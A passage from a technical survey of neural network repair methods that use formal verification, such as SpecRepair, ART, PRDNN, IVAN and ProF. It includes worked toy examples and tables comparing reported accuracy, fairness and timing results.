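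No competition entrant had to supply proofs in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list requiring them for unsat answers as a longer-term goal.

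## Repair by retraining, with a verifier in the loop

A counterexample shows that a network is wrong at one input, but not how to change its weights. One remedy is to add the input to the training data with a better label, retrain, and verify again. NeVer did this in 2010. Later tools use the same loop but search for errors and retrain in different ways.

### NeVer's repair experiments

NeVer narrows its boxes whenever the solver returns a spurious counterexample. When repairing a network, it also adds that input to the training set and trains a new network. Pulina and Tacchella reasoned that a slightly less accurate network would break the limit at such an input.

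Whether a counterexample is spurious depends on the range being tested. In the robot-arm experiment, NeVer was checking a range of ±0.575 metres when HySAT returned the input with the prediction of 0.484 metres. The counterexample was spurious because this prediction fell within that range, but the prediction was still far outside the ±0.35 metres that Pulina and Tacchella wanted.

They first repaired the network by hand. They added this one input to the 141 training examples, with the simulator's output as its label, then trained a new network and looked for the tightest range they could prove. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one randomly chosen input added instead. They then repeated the experiment, starting from the enlarged training set.

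| Round | Range proved after adding the counterexample | Ranges proved after adding a random input |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | ±0.575 | – |
| First | ±0.4 | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| Second | ±0.355 | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

If the choice of input made no difference, the counterexample would produce the best of eleven networks in both rounds only about once in 121 attempts. But the experiment does not show that a verifier is needed to find such inputs. The network's predictions at the random inputs were mostly within the range, so sampling many inputs and adding the one with the most extreme prediction might have worked as well.

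Retraining with one of the random additions produced a network with a provable range of ±0.6, worse than the original network's. Pulina and Tacchella warn that retraining with even one extra example can lose a range that NeVer had already proved. They had no theoretical explanation for why the counterexamples helped.

Most applications have no simulator to supply the right answer, so the automatic version uses the network's own prediction as the label. These labels add no new information about the robot arm, but they may help because NeVer adds an input only if the real network's prediction there is within the range, so each new example trains the next network toward an acceptable value at a risky input.

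The automatic version proved ±0.45 metres in three rounds and 3.1 seconds, but failed at ±0.425. At ±0.35, it took 9.5 seconds to report "unsafe", most of it spent on training, compared with 1.95 seconds without repair. When the boxes were not narrowed between rounds (p fixed at 0.5), NeVer needed 36 rounds and 59 seconds to prove ±0.45, and the added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set, which risks overfitting.

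A "safe" answer applies only to the last network NeVer trained. If the solver returns a real counterexample, the automatic loop stops and reports "unsafe", so it never trains on the violations that most need repair. Pulina and Tacchella gave no figures for the accuracy of the repaired networks.

### SpecRepair: search, retrain, then verify

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) trains the network on real violations and runs the verifier only at the end. For each rule, it defines a function of the input that is negative exactly where the network breaks the rule. Under the ACAS Xu rule φ2, "clear of conflict" must not have the worst (highest) score, so the function is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict".

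A general-purpose optimiser then searches for the input where this function is lowest. It could stop at the first negative value, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that training on the worst violation led to more successful repairs.

SpecRepair retrains the network on its original data with a penalty added to the loss. The penalty for each counterexample is the size of the violation times a weight μ, which starts at 1 and doubles each time the violation remains after a round of training.

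Suppose the example network must satisfy y ≤ 1.5, and training can change only one number, w:

y = w·[ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)].

Let the ordinary loss be 10·(w − 1)², so that the original data favours w = 1. At the counterexample (1, 0) the output is 2w, and SpecRepair would minimise

10·(w − 1)² + μ·max(0, 2w − 1.5).

| μ | Best w | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before repair) | 1 | 2 |
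| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The violation disappears at μ = 4, and the ordinary loss has risen from 0 to 0.625.

Retraining removes only the violations that the search has found, so SpecRepair searches again. When it finds no more, it runs ERAN, a verifier that uses abstract interpretation. If ERAN proves the property, the new network is guaranteed to satisfy it. If ERAN finds another counterexample, the loop continues. If ERAN returns "unknown", the new network has no guarantee.

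Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, allowing three hours for each. They compared it with nRepair, which sends offending inputs to a modified copy of the network, and DL2, which builds the rule into the training loss without checking the result. They ran ERAN on the final networks from every tool. A fourth tool, which computes new weights directly, never finished in time.

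| Tool | Tasks repaired | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |

The original training data is not public, so "accuracy" here means how often the repaired network chooses the same advisory as the original on uniformly sampled inputs. By this measure, SpecRepair changed the network's behavior very little. However, uniform samples may miss rare situations, and repeating any mistake the original made counts as correct.

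The success rate is also weak evidence of how well the tools handle harder repairs. Of the 36 tasks, 33 concerned φ2, the rule whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable, and all the successful repairs were among these. No tool succeeded on the other three, which concerned φ7, a combination of five rules, and φ8, where the violation was a genuine error.

For image classifiers, each task was to make a network robust around one or more images. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 single-image tasks on an MNIST network, and the median accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. It also succeeded every time with ten images at once, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 at once, it succeeded in three of four attempts. On a CIFAR-10 network, it repaired 88 of 100 cases, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6%. The original network would probably have improved with more training anyway, so we can't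 tell from this result how the repair itself affected accuracy.

### ART: training on the bounds themselves

SpecRepair penalises violations at individual points. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, instead penalise what abstract interpretation cannot rule out over a whole region. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs on each region of the input set.
2. Measure how far the worst output within those bounds is from satisfying the property. This is the correctness loss.
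3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the correctness loss and the ordinary training loss.
4. Split some of the regions, using the correctness loss as a guide.

Gradient descent works because the bounds are computed from the weights using operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum, so a training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the bounds.

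Splitting the input region prevents training from correcting errors that do not exist. The example network satisfies y ≤ 2.5, but interval arithmetic on the full square gives an upper bound of 4, so the correctness loss is 1.5. Training on that loss would change the weights of a network that is already correct. Cutting the range of x2 into two slices reduces the loss to 0.5, and four slices reduce it to 0.

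Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network for a self-driving car. The network takes an object's speed and angle and outputs scores for "report" and "ignore". The required property is that "report" scores higher than "ignore" for any object in front of the car that is stationary or approaching. The initial network violates this property, since for one approaching object it outputs 5.25 for "ignore" and 1.5 for "report".

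Interval bounds on the full input set allow "ignore" to win by up to 11.875. Halving both input ranges lowers this bound to 9.125. The true maximum is 6.375. After 11 rounds of training, with the input set divided into 76 regions, the correctness loss reached 0.

Once ART brings the loss to 0 on every region, the bounds prove that the property holds for every input, so no separate verifier is needed. If the loss on any region is above 0, ART guarantees nothing, though the property may still hold because the bounds can be loose.

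Lin and colleagues tested ART on ACAS Xu and reported that accuracy often fell only slightly, if at all. In a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, ART repaired violations of property φ2 in all five ACAS Xu networks tested.

### Reusing the previous proof

Any change to the weights invalidates earlier proofs, so a repair loop with a separate verifier may have to solve several nearly identical queries. Incremental verification is meant to avoid some of this work. Yang and colleagues' tool DeepInc and the 2023 tool IVAN both start from the tree of cases that a verifier built for the old network and check that tree's leaves on the new one.

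The proof that the example network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 has three leaves. Retraining might raise the first neuron's output weight from 1 to 1.1 or 1.3.

| Leaf | Largest y, old network | Weight 1.1 | Weight 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both neurons active | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With the weight at 1.1, three bounds are enough to prove the property again. A fresh search would compute five, because it would also bound the two cases it has to split. With the weight at 1.3, the old leaves lead directly to a real counterexample, (1, 1), where y = 2.6.

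Reusing the splits is sound because the leaves cover every combination of phases whatever the weights are, and the verifier computes a new bound for each leaf instead of relying on the old results. Both networks must have the same neurons for the splits to correspond.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), which presents IVAN, gives a limit on how much the last layer's weights can change before the old tree might stop working. The limit is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by the greatest possible length of the vector of last-hidden-layer outputs. For a property on a combination of outputs, the limit is also divided by the length of the property's coefficient vector. In the example, the margin is 0.5 and the greatest length is 2, so any change of total size up to 0.25 is safe. When the first neuron's weight is 1.25, the largest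 output is exactly 2.5.

#### DeepInc

DeepInc replays an earlier Reluplex search on the new network. For each leaf that was unsatisfiable, it fixes the same ReLU phases, recomputes the bounds and tightens them with linear programs. If this does not reproduce the contradiction, it resumes the full search from that leaf.

If the old answer was sat, DeepInc starts with the leaf that contained the counterexample. It then tries the leaves the old search never reached, beginning with those whose phases differ least from the first leaf's. It checks the old unsat leaves last, since they are least likely to contain a new counterexample.

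The original design also restored the old tableau's choice of basic variables. Yang and colleagues found that this rarely helped and left it out of the version they tested, so DeepInc mainly reuses the list of splits.

DeepInc was tested on five ACAS Xu networks whose weights had been changed at random, with the maximum change ranging from 0.1% to 5%. The tests covered four of the standard ACAS Xu properties and three robustness properties. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases, and Marabou's total running time was twice as long. DeepInc could re-prove about 86% to 89% of the unsat leaves from the earlier search tree without further search, and this share hardly depended on the size of the change.

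DeepInc was about 42 times as fast as Marabou on sat queries and 1.6 times as fast on unsat ones. When DeepInc found a counterexample faster than Marabou, the counterexample was in the same leaf as the old one more than 90% of the time. In the sat cases where DeepInc was slower, the counterexample was always in another leaf, so DeepInc had wasted time on the old leaf.

#### IVAN

IVAN uses branch and bound and also removes splits that contributed little to the old proof. It scores each split by the smaller of the bound improvements in its two halves. If the score is below a threshold, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only the subtree under one half, applying that subtree's splits to the whole case. The new leaves still cover every case, so pruning does not affect soundness. In an example with four ReLUs, a fresh search computes nine bounds, while starting from the old leaves takes five and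 starting from the pruned tree takes three.

If the pruned tree is not enough, IVAN keeps splitting, giving priority to neurons that worked well before. Ugare and colleagues tested it on networks with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits and on networks with random changes. The table gives the range of average speed-ups for five image classifiers. A figure below 1 means IVAN was slower than starting afresh.

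| Change to the weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.87–4.43 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.25–2.02 |
| Random, 2% | 1.29–1.97 |
| Random, 5% | 0.57–1.57 |
| Random, 10% | 0.57–1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues report overall average speedups of 2.4 times for rounded image classifiers and 3.8 times for rounded ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, pruning reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy queries became slightly slower because IVAN has to store the tree. After large changes to a network, the old splits no longer suit it, and IVAN wastes time on them.

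Neither experiment used repaired networks, for which the gains are probably smaller. A successful repair changes the answer for the broken property from sat to unsat. The old search stopped at its first counterexample, so the new proof may have to cover large parts of the tree that were left unexplored. The random changes in DeepInc's tests never altered an answer, so its large gains on sat queries do not apply to the final proof of a repair. The gain of 1.6 times is a better guide for properties that held before and should still hold.

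#### Learned conflicts

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* instead keeps the conclusions of earlier queries. Its method, implemented in Marabou, saves the learned clauses, which record impossible combinations of phases, and gives them to a SAT solver when the next query begins. This is sound if the network is the same and the new query's input set and set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones, because those combinations are then still impossible.

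A solver cannot safely reuse learned clauses after the weights change. The three clauses learned from the example network contradict each other, which proves y ≤ 2.5 for that network. If a solver reused them for the network with weight 1.3, it would immediately return unsat, although (1, 1) is a counterexample.

In a repair loop, the method can therefore save work only between changes to the weights. One test took its queries from such a loop, a program that trains a network to certify the safety of a spacecraft docking system, verifies it, and adds any counterexamples to the training data. Some queries were too hard to solve at once, so the verifier split their input sets into smaller boxes, and each box inherited the clauses from the larger one. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, the method cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

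Another test used binary search to find the largest change to which an MNIST network is robust. The search tries both larger and smaller changes, but a query can inherit clauses only from earlier queries with larger changes. The verifier sped up by a factor of 1.35. In a third test, on explaining image classifications, recording the clauses sometimes slowed the verifier slightly for about the first 20 seconds.

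### Fixing one property without breaking others

A network usually has to satisfy several properties, and repairing it to satisfy one can make it violate another. A tool can include all the properties in the training loss if there are only a few, but this is impractical for a very large set, such as robustness around every likely input.

To try to protect the other properties, Yang and colleagues modified ART so that no weight can change by more than a fixed percentage of its original value. Under this restriction, the correctness loss often did not reach 0, so they stopped training once it fell below a small threshold and then ran DeepInc on the broken property. The method outputs a repaired network only if DeepInc returns unsat.

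They tested it on five ACAS Xu networks that violated φ2. The properties to preserve were φ1, φ3, φ4 and ten randomly chosen robustness properties. They compared it with other methods, including CARE, which looks for the weights responsible for the violation, and PRDNN, which computes new weights with a linear program. The first four columns of figures give the number of networks for which a proof succeeded after repair.

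| Method | φ2 repaired | φ1 holds | φ3 holds | φ4 holds | Robustness properties that hold (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 72% |
| PRDNN | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| ART | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 68% |
| Limit of 1% | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 70% |
| Limit of 3% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 74% |
| Limit of 5% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 76% |

Some proofs are missing because the verifier timed out, not because it found a violation. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method is better at preserving properties, especially robustness, but the evidence that it improves on ordinary ART is weak. The 5% limit preserved four more of the 50 robustness properties than ART did, but it left φ2 unrepaired on two networks. ART repaired φ2 on all five networks and kept the other three rules intact.

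The results also omit how many of the robustness properties held before the repair. Even with weight changes of at most 1%, only 70% held afterwards, so some had probably failed from the start.

Limiting weight changes to 5% does not guarantee that the repaired network keeps its other properties. Yang and colleagues chose this limit because random changes of up to 5% had not altered any answer in their earlier tests. But training does not change weights at random, and within the same limit it changed the answer for φ2 on three of the five networks. It could change the answer for another property too, so each property that matters needs its own proof on the repaired network.

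## Repair by solving for new weights

A repair tool can find new weights without retraining the network by treating them as unknowns in a set of constraints, which it usually gives to a solver. With any solution, the network satisfies the required property on the inputs the constraints cover. The solver can also look for the smallest change to the weights, in the hope that a small change will preserve the rest of the network's behaviour.

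### Why weights are harder to solve for than inputs

In a verification query the weights are constants, so every weighted sum is linear in the unknown inputs. Unknown weights break this, even for a single known input. With unknown weights, the example network becomes

y = c1·ReLU(a1·x1 + b1·x2) + c2·ReLU(a2·x1 + b2·x2).

At the input (1, 0), with both neurons active, y = c1·a1 + c2·a2. Both terms are products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle. Each additional layer adds a factor, so an ACAS Xu network, with seven layers of weights, has products of seven unknowns. If the repair must hold over a whole region, the inputs are unknown as well.

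Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, avoid multiplying unknown weights together by changing only one layer. For a known input, the layers before that layer compute known numbers, and the layers after it have known weights. The unknown weight changes then act as the inputs of a new, smaller network, and finding a repair becomes an ordinary verification query.

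Suppose the example network should output at most 1.8 at (1, 0), and only the first layer may change. The weights on x2 don't matter there, so the query asks for changes w1 and w2, each of size at most δ, such that

ReLU(1 + w1) + ReLU(1 + w2) ≤ 1.8.

If the query is satisfiable, the solution gives the new weights, and binary search finds the smallest δ that works, which is 0.1. Repairing the network for several inputs at once requires a query with one copy of the network per input, which quickly becomes too hard to solve.

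The output layer is the easiest to repair, because no ReLU follows it and the constraints are linear. Goldberger and colleagues used a linear program there to minimise the largest change to any single weight. A linear program can also minimise the total change, with one extra variable per weight, and later tools do this. Goldberger and colleagues thought it couldn't, because the total change involves absolute values.

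### A small change can do a lot of damage

Goldberger and colleagues tested their method on watermarks, which are secret inputs that a network's owner trains it to label oddly, so that the owner can recognise a copy. They looked for the smallest change to the output layer that would make an MNIST network with 150 hidden neurons forget some of its 100 watermarks. The table gives the network's average accuracy on ordinary digits after this change.

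| Watermarks removed | Minimising the largest single change | Minimising the total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | – |
| 100 | 5% | – |

These repairs are provably the smallest for that layer, yet correcting a single input reduced accuracy by up to 41 percentage points. In one example, minimising the largest change moved almost all 1,500 output weights by about 0.3, while minimising the total change moved one weight by 35. Watermark labels are unusually hard to change because the network was deliberately trained to produce them, so ordinary repairs may do less harm. Even so, the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to how much the network's behaviour changes.

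Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair an ACAS Xu network with a loop that verified the rule, added the counterexample to a list, and found the smallest change that fixed every counterexample on the list. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still verifying the third repair. The counterexamples lay far apart, so fixing one did little to fix the others.

### Choosing targets for inner layers

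A repair to the output layer aims for the right label, but an inner layer has no such target, and tracing its effect through all the later layers produces many constraints. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses activation patterns as targets instead. It runs many correctly labelled inputs through the network and learns which neurons in a layer are usually active or inactive for each label. When the network mislabels an input, NNrepair looks for neurons that break the pattern for the right label. It then picks the incoming weights that carry more signal on failing inputs than on passing ones, and solves for small changes to them.

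In their example, correctly labelled inputs of class 0 leave one neuron of the second layer inactive and the other active. A mislabelled input activates both. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches off the neuron that should be inactive and corrects the label, without changing the activation patterns of the inputs that were already labelled correctly.

To keep the constraints manageable, NNrepair solves for each label separately and then combines the resulting "expert" networks. Usman and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 45.56 percentage points on images containing an attacker's hidden trigger and 10.40 on adversarial images, but only 0.20 on ordinary ones.

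The patterns come from data, so an input can match one and still get the wrong label. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that uses Marabou to try to prove such rules within a box around the data. If the proof fails, the tool tries a smaller region, and eventually a single input.

In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) change several layers by guessing what a middle layer should output on each faulty input. Fixing those values splits the network in two, and each half can be repaired by changing one layer. In their toy network, the smallest one-layer repair has size 2.21. Their tool, 3M-DNN, instead lowers one neuron's value from 0.01 to 0, which takes a weight change of 0.01. Because later layers multiply that value by 1,000, a change of 2.1 in the output layer is then enough, for a total of 2.11.

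There are infinitely many values to guess, so 3M-DNN searches until its time runs out and returns the best repair it has found. This repair fixes the listed inputs, but a smaller one may exist.

### Point repair and region repair

A point repair guarantees the right output on a finite list of inputs, while a region repair covers every input in a set. The difference shows up when the example network must satisfy y ≤ 1.8 on the whole square and only its output weights may change:

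y = c1·ReLU(x1 + x2) + c2·ReLU(x1 − x2).

The weights (c1, c2) start at (1, 1). Suppose a verifier has returned the input (1, 0) as a counterexample, where y = 2. Both neurons output 1 there, so a point repair has to satisfy c1 + c2 ≤ 1.8. The smallest total change is 0.2, for example by changing the weights to (0.8, 1). But at the input (1, −1) the neurons output 0 and 2, so y is still 2 after this repair.

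A region repair can use the network's four triangular linear regions. Their boundaries depend only on the first layer, so changing the output weights does not move them. The output is affine on each triangle and therefore reaches its maximum at a corner.

| Corner | First neuron | Second neuron | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | none |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2·c1 ≤ 1.8 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2·c2 ≤ 1.8 |
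| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | none |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | none |

The smallest repair is (0.9, 0.9), which keeps y at or below 1.8 everywhere. Its total change is also 0.2, so the point repair could have produced these weights by chance. Minimising the largest single change would have guaranteed them, but the constraint at (1, 0) does not.

The region repair also changes outputs that were already acceptable. At (0.5, 0), for example, y falls from 1 to 0.9.

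### PRDNN: separating phases from values

Checking the corners works for the output layer because its weights do not affect any neuron's phase. Changing an earlier layer moves the boundaries between linear regions, so the old corners are no longer the right places to check. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this by giving the network two copies of its weights. The "activation channel" keeps the original weights and determines the phases. The "value channel" computes the output using those phases, and the repair changes only this copy. With new value weights p and q, the first neuron of the example becomes

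h1 = p·x1 + q·x2 if x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The linear regions now stay fixed whichever layer the repair changes. For any given input, the output also depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the value channel:

new output = old output + J·Δ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and J gives the output's rate of change with respect to each weight. The formula is exact, so a linear program finds the smallest one-layer repair. If the program has no solution, no repair of this kind exists for that layer.

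The tool PRDNN can also make point repairs to networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons. The value channel replaces each neuron's activation function with its tangent at the point that the activation channel computes. Region repair requires piecewise-linear activation functions.

The repaired network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump noticeably between nearly identical inputs. Suppose PRDNN repairs the first layer of the example so that y ≤ 1.8. One of the smallest repairs lowers the weight on x1 from 1 to 0.8 in both neurons. This gives y = 1.6·x1 in the right triangle and y = 0.8·x1 + x2 in the top triangle. On the diagonal between them, these formulas give 1.6·x1 and 1.8·x1, so the output jumps by 0.2 at (1, 1). The guarantee still holds because PRDNN constrains a shared corner once for every region that touches it. The repaired network also has to evaluate both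 channels for each input.

Solving the linear program takes time polynomial in the number of corners, but that number may be very large. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that a network with m neurons has on the order of m^n linear regions over an n-dimensional set. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, that means about 90,000 regions on a two-dimensional slice and 2.4 trillion on the full five-dimensional input set. PRDNN therefore repairs networks on lines and planes.

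### How PRDNN compares with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on the faulty inputs alone. The table shows, in percentage points, the accuracy lost on inputs unlike the repaired ones and the accuracy gained on similar faulty inputs that were not part of the repair.

| Task and method | Accuracy lost | Accuracy gained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
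| 752 photographs, PRDNN (best layer) | 5.3 | not measured | 8 min |
| 752 photographs, fine-tuning (two settings) | 13.4 and 15.4 | not measured | 153 and 82 min |
| Foggy digits, PRDNN (second layer) | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 min |
| Foggy digits, PRDNN (third layer) | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning (better setting) | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning (worse setting) | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 s |
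| ACAS Xu, PRDNN | 0 | 94.7 | 21 s |
| ACAS Xu, fine-tuning | 11.9 | 96.0 | 78 min, unfinished |

The photographs were real images that networks tend to misclassify. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image classifier with about 728,000 weights, labelled 18.6% of them correctly. PRDNN could make it label all 752 correctly by changing any one of seven layers. It timed out on another layer and proved that two more could not be repaired. The table shows the layer whose repair lost the least accuracy, which a user would have to find by trying each layer. Repairing every layer in sequence took more than four hours, longer than fine-tuning.

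For the digits, each repair covered 100 lines, each running from a clean image to the same image in fog. PRDNN reduced these lines to 16,024 corners and guarantees the right label for every amount of fog along them. Fine-tuning gives no such guarantee, but with the better setting it did clearly better on new foggy images and lost only slightly more accuracy than PRDNN's second-layer repair. With a learning rate five times higher, fine-tuning badly damaged the network.

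In the ACAS Xu task, PRDNN repaired a network on ten two-dimensional slices of the input set of rule φ8. The rule allows either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express "or", so Sotoudeh and Thakur required the repaired network to give whichever of the two the original network had scored higher. The repaired network provably satisfied the rule on those slices but still broke it on 290 of 5,466 other known counterexamples.

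Sotoudeh and Thakur's program, PRDNN, covered more than 150,000 corners in under 30 seconds. They contrast this with Goldberger and colleagues' program, which took several days to repair three points. But the earlier program was meant to prove the rule for the whole five-dimensional input set, which PRDNN did not attempt.

The zero in the table comes from sampled points, so the network's behavior may have changed elsewhere. PRDNN's repairs did much worse on robustness in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

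### Keeping the architecture or adding a patch

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents APRNN, which returns an ordinary network with the same layers as the original. It can change several layers at once, and avoids products of unknowns by changing the weights of one layer and only the biases of later ones. APRNN requires every neuron to have the same phase at all of the region's corners, rather than dividing the region into its linear regions. The network is then affine on the whole region, so constraints at the corners are enough.

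In the example, the edge from (1, −1) to (1, 1) meets this condition because both neurons are active all along it. Solving the constraints at its two ends gives (0.9, 0.9). The full square does not meet the condition, since neuron 1 is active at (1, 1) and inactive at (−1, −1). Adding 2 to both biases would make both neurons active everywhere, but the network would then be a single affine function on the square. Repairing a large region in this way can therefore erase much of what the network had learned there.

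REASSURE, described in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network for each linear region that contains a known fault. Within the region, the patch adds an affine correction to the output. Extra ReLUs reduce the correction to zero just outside the region, so the output stays continuous and inputs farther away keep their old outputs. In the example, three of the four triangles contain violations of y ≤ 1.8, so REASSURE would need three patches. The fourth triangle, on the left, would change only near its edges. The drawback is that the network grows with every faulty region.

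*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE are all limited by enforcing a property at the corners of the input region. A box over d inputs has 2^d corners, which is 32 for ACAS Xu but 2^784 for an MNIST image. These tools therefore cannot make an image classifier robust in a box around an image.

### Repairs built on bounds

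Bound propagation covers a whole box without visiting its corners. If the weights are unknown, the bounds become formulas in the weights, and a repair has to bring the bound below the threshold. For the output weights of the example, as long as neither is negative, interval arithmetic gives

y ≤ 2·c1 + 2·c2.

The triangle relaxation gives c1·(z1/2 + 1) + c2·(z2/2 + 1), and the largest value of this expression on the square is

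c1 + c2 + max(c1, c2).

Requiring each bound to be at most 1.8 leads to very different repairs:

| Constraint | A smallest repair | Total change | True maximum afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Corners of the linear regions | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Triangle relaxation | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Intervals | (0.45, 0.45) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In verification, a loose bound produces an "unknown". In repair, it produces a correct network that has changed more than it needed to.

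In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Zhe Tao and Aditya Thakur express tight linear bounds on each neuron with the new weights as variables, so one linear program can choose the weights and prove the property together. They report provable repairs of networks from the verification competition within 45 seconds. They also repaired the local robustness of sentiment classifiers based on BERT, a language model that is small by current standards.

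#### ProF

ProF, the tool that Ma and colleagues presented in 2026, repairs individual fairness, which requires a network to make the same decision about two people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender, race or age. Each person in the repair set has a neighbourhood containing all such variants, and some versions of the property also allow small differences in another attribute. ProF works in two steps:

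1. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent, to shrink the bounds on the last hidden layer's outputs over each neighbourhood. A second term in the loss preserves accuracy on a small sample of the training data.
2. Solve for the smallest change to the output layer that gives every neighbourhood a single decision.

The second step again contains products of unknowns, because both the output weights and the hidden values can vary. If the hidden values lie in a box, only the two ends of each value's range matter, and the constraints become linear. But a box is a loose bound, as the interval row of the table shows. ProF therefore uses linear bounds that relate the hidden values to the inputs.

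For given output weights, the smallest output within those bounds is the optimal value of a linear program. This program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, in which the new weights are never multiplied by another unknown. The solver can therefore choose the weights and the dual's variables together. ProF also needs a binary variable for each neighbourhood, to record whether its members should all get a yes or all get a no, which makes the whole problem a MILP.

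Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four data sets about income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending, with 100 people in each repair set. The table gives averages over nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. GRFT, which scored best on fairness among the three rival methods, uses gradient descent to reduce the difference between outputs for similar people.

| | Before repair | ProF | GRFT |
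|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair neighbourhoods in the repair set | 9.22% | 0% | 2.78% |
| Unfair cases in the full data set | 10.56% | 0.43% | 3.02% |
| Unfair cases among random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 1.31% |
| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | – | 2.27 | 3.32 |
| Time | – | 18 s | about 1 s |

The measured reduction in unfair cases on the full data sets was 95.93% for ProF and 71.44% for GRFT. ProF's guarantee covers only the first row. If gender is the only protected attribute and has two values, each neighbourhood consists of one person and one counterpart, so the guarantee covers only about 200 cases.

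A network that gives everyone the same answer has no unfair cases, so the fairness figures mean little without the accuracy. On the German credit data, the repaired networks had no unfair cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.67% to 69.67%. About 70% of the applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be about as accurate. The results for reoffending and age are more convincing. Unfair cases there fell from 44.86% to 0.49%, while accuracy fell from 73.85% to 70.28%.

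#### PatchPro

Chi and colleagues' tool PatchPro repairs the robustness of image classifiers. It keeps the original network and trains a separate patch network for each box around an image. The repaired network checks which box, if any, an input image falls in and adds the output of that box's patch network to the original output.

PatchPro trains each patch the way ART trains a whole network, using a loss computed from bounds. It gets these bounds from DeepPoly and splits the box if training stalls. On several image data sets, Chi and colleagues report provable repairs in every case they tried.

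Testing exactly which box an input falls in makes the guarantee easy to state, but the output can jump at a box's boundary. Suppose the example network gets a patch for the box with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, where y = 2·x1. A patch that always outputs −0.2 lowers the maximum there from 2 to 1.8, but just outside the box, at (1, 0.26), the output is still 2.

PatchPro uses a heuristic rule to apply existing patches to images outside all the boxes. This may improve robustness on those images, but the proofs do not cover it. Because of this rule, the repair can change the output for any input, although the original weights stay the same.

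### Repair without a guarantee

Most repair tools search for weights that work well on samples, without proving that the repair is correct. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) argues that constraint-based methods struggle with large networks and often support only certain activation functions or properties. Its tool, SHARPEN, first estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the faulty outputs. It then adjusts the neurons with the highest estimated contributions using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tries random variations and favors the directions that have helped so far.

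SHARPEN does this search without gradients, and it can target hidden triggers, adversarial images or unfairness with the same procedure. Sun and colleagues report better overall scores than earlier tools on all three, with an accuracy loss typically below 2%. A repair counts as successful if the measured rate of violations falls below a chosen threshold, so some violations may remain even among the samples. For hidden triggers, SHARPEN finds the suspicious neurons by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, which the user may not have.

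Heuristic repair is often, but not always, faster. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GRFT took about a second and ProF took 18 seconds. CARE, which also searches for new weights without a proof, took 244 seconds and left more unfair cases than either.
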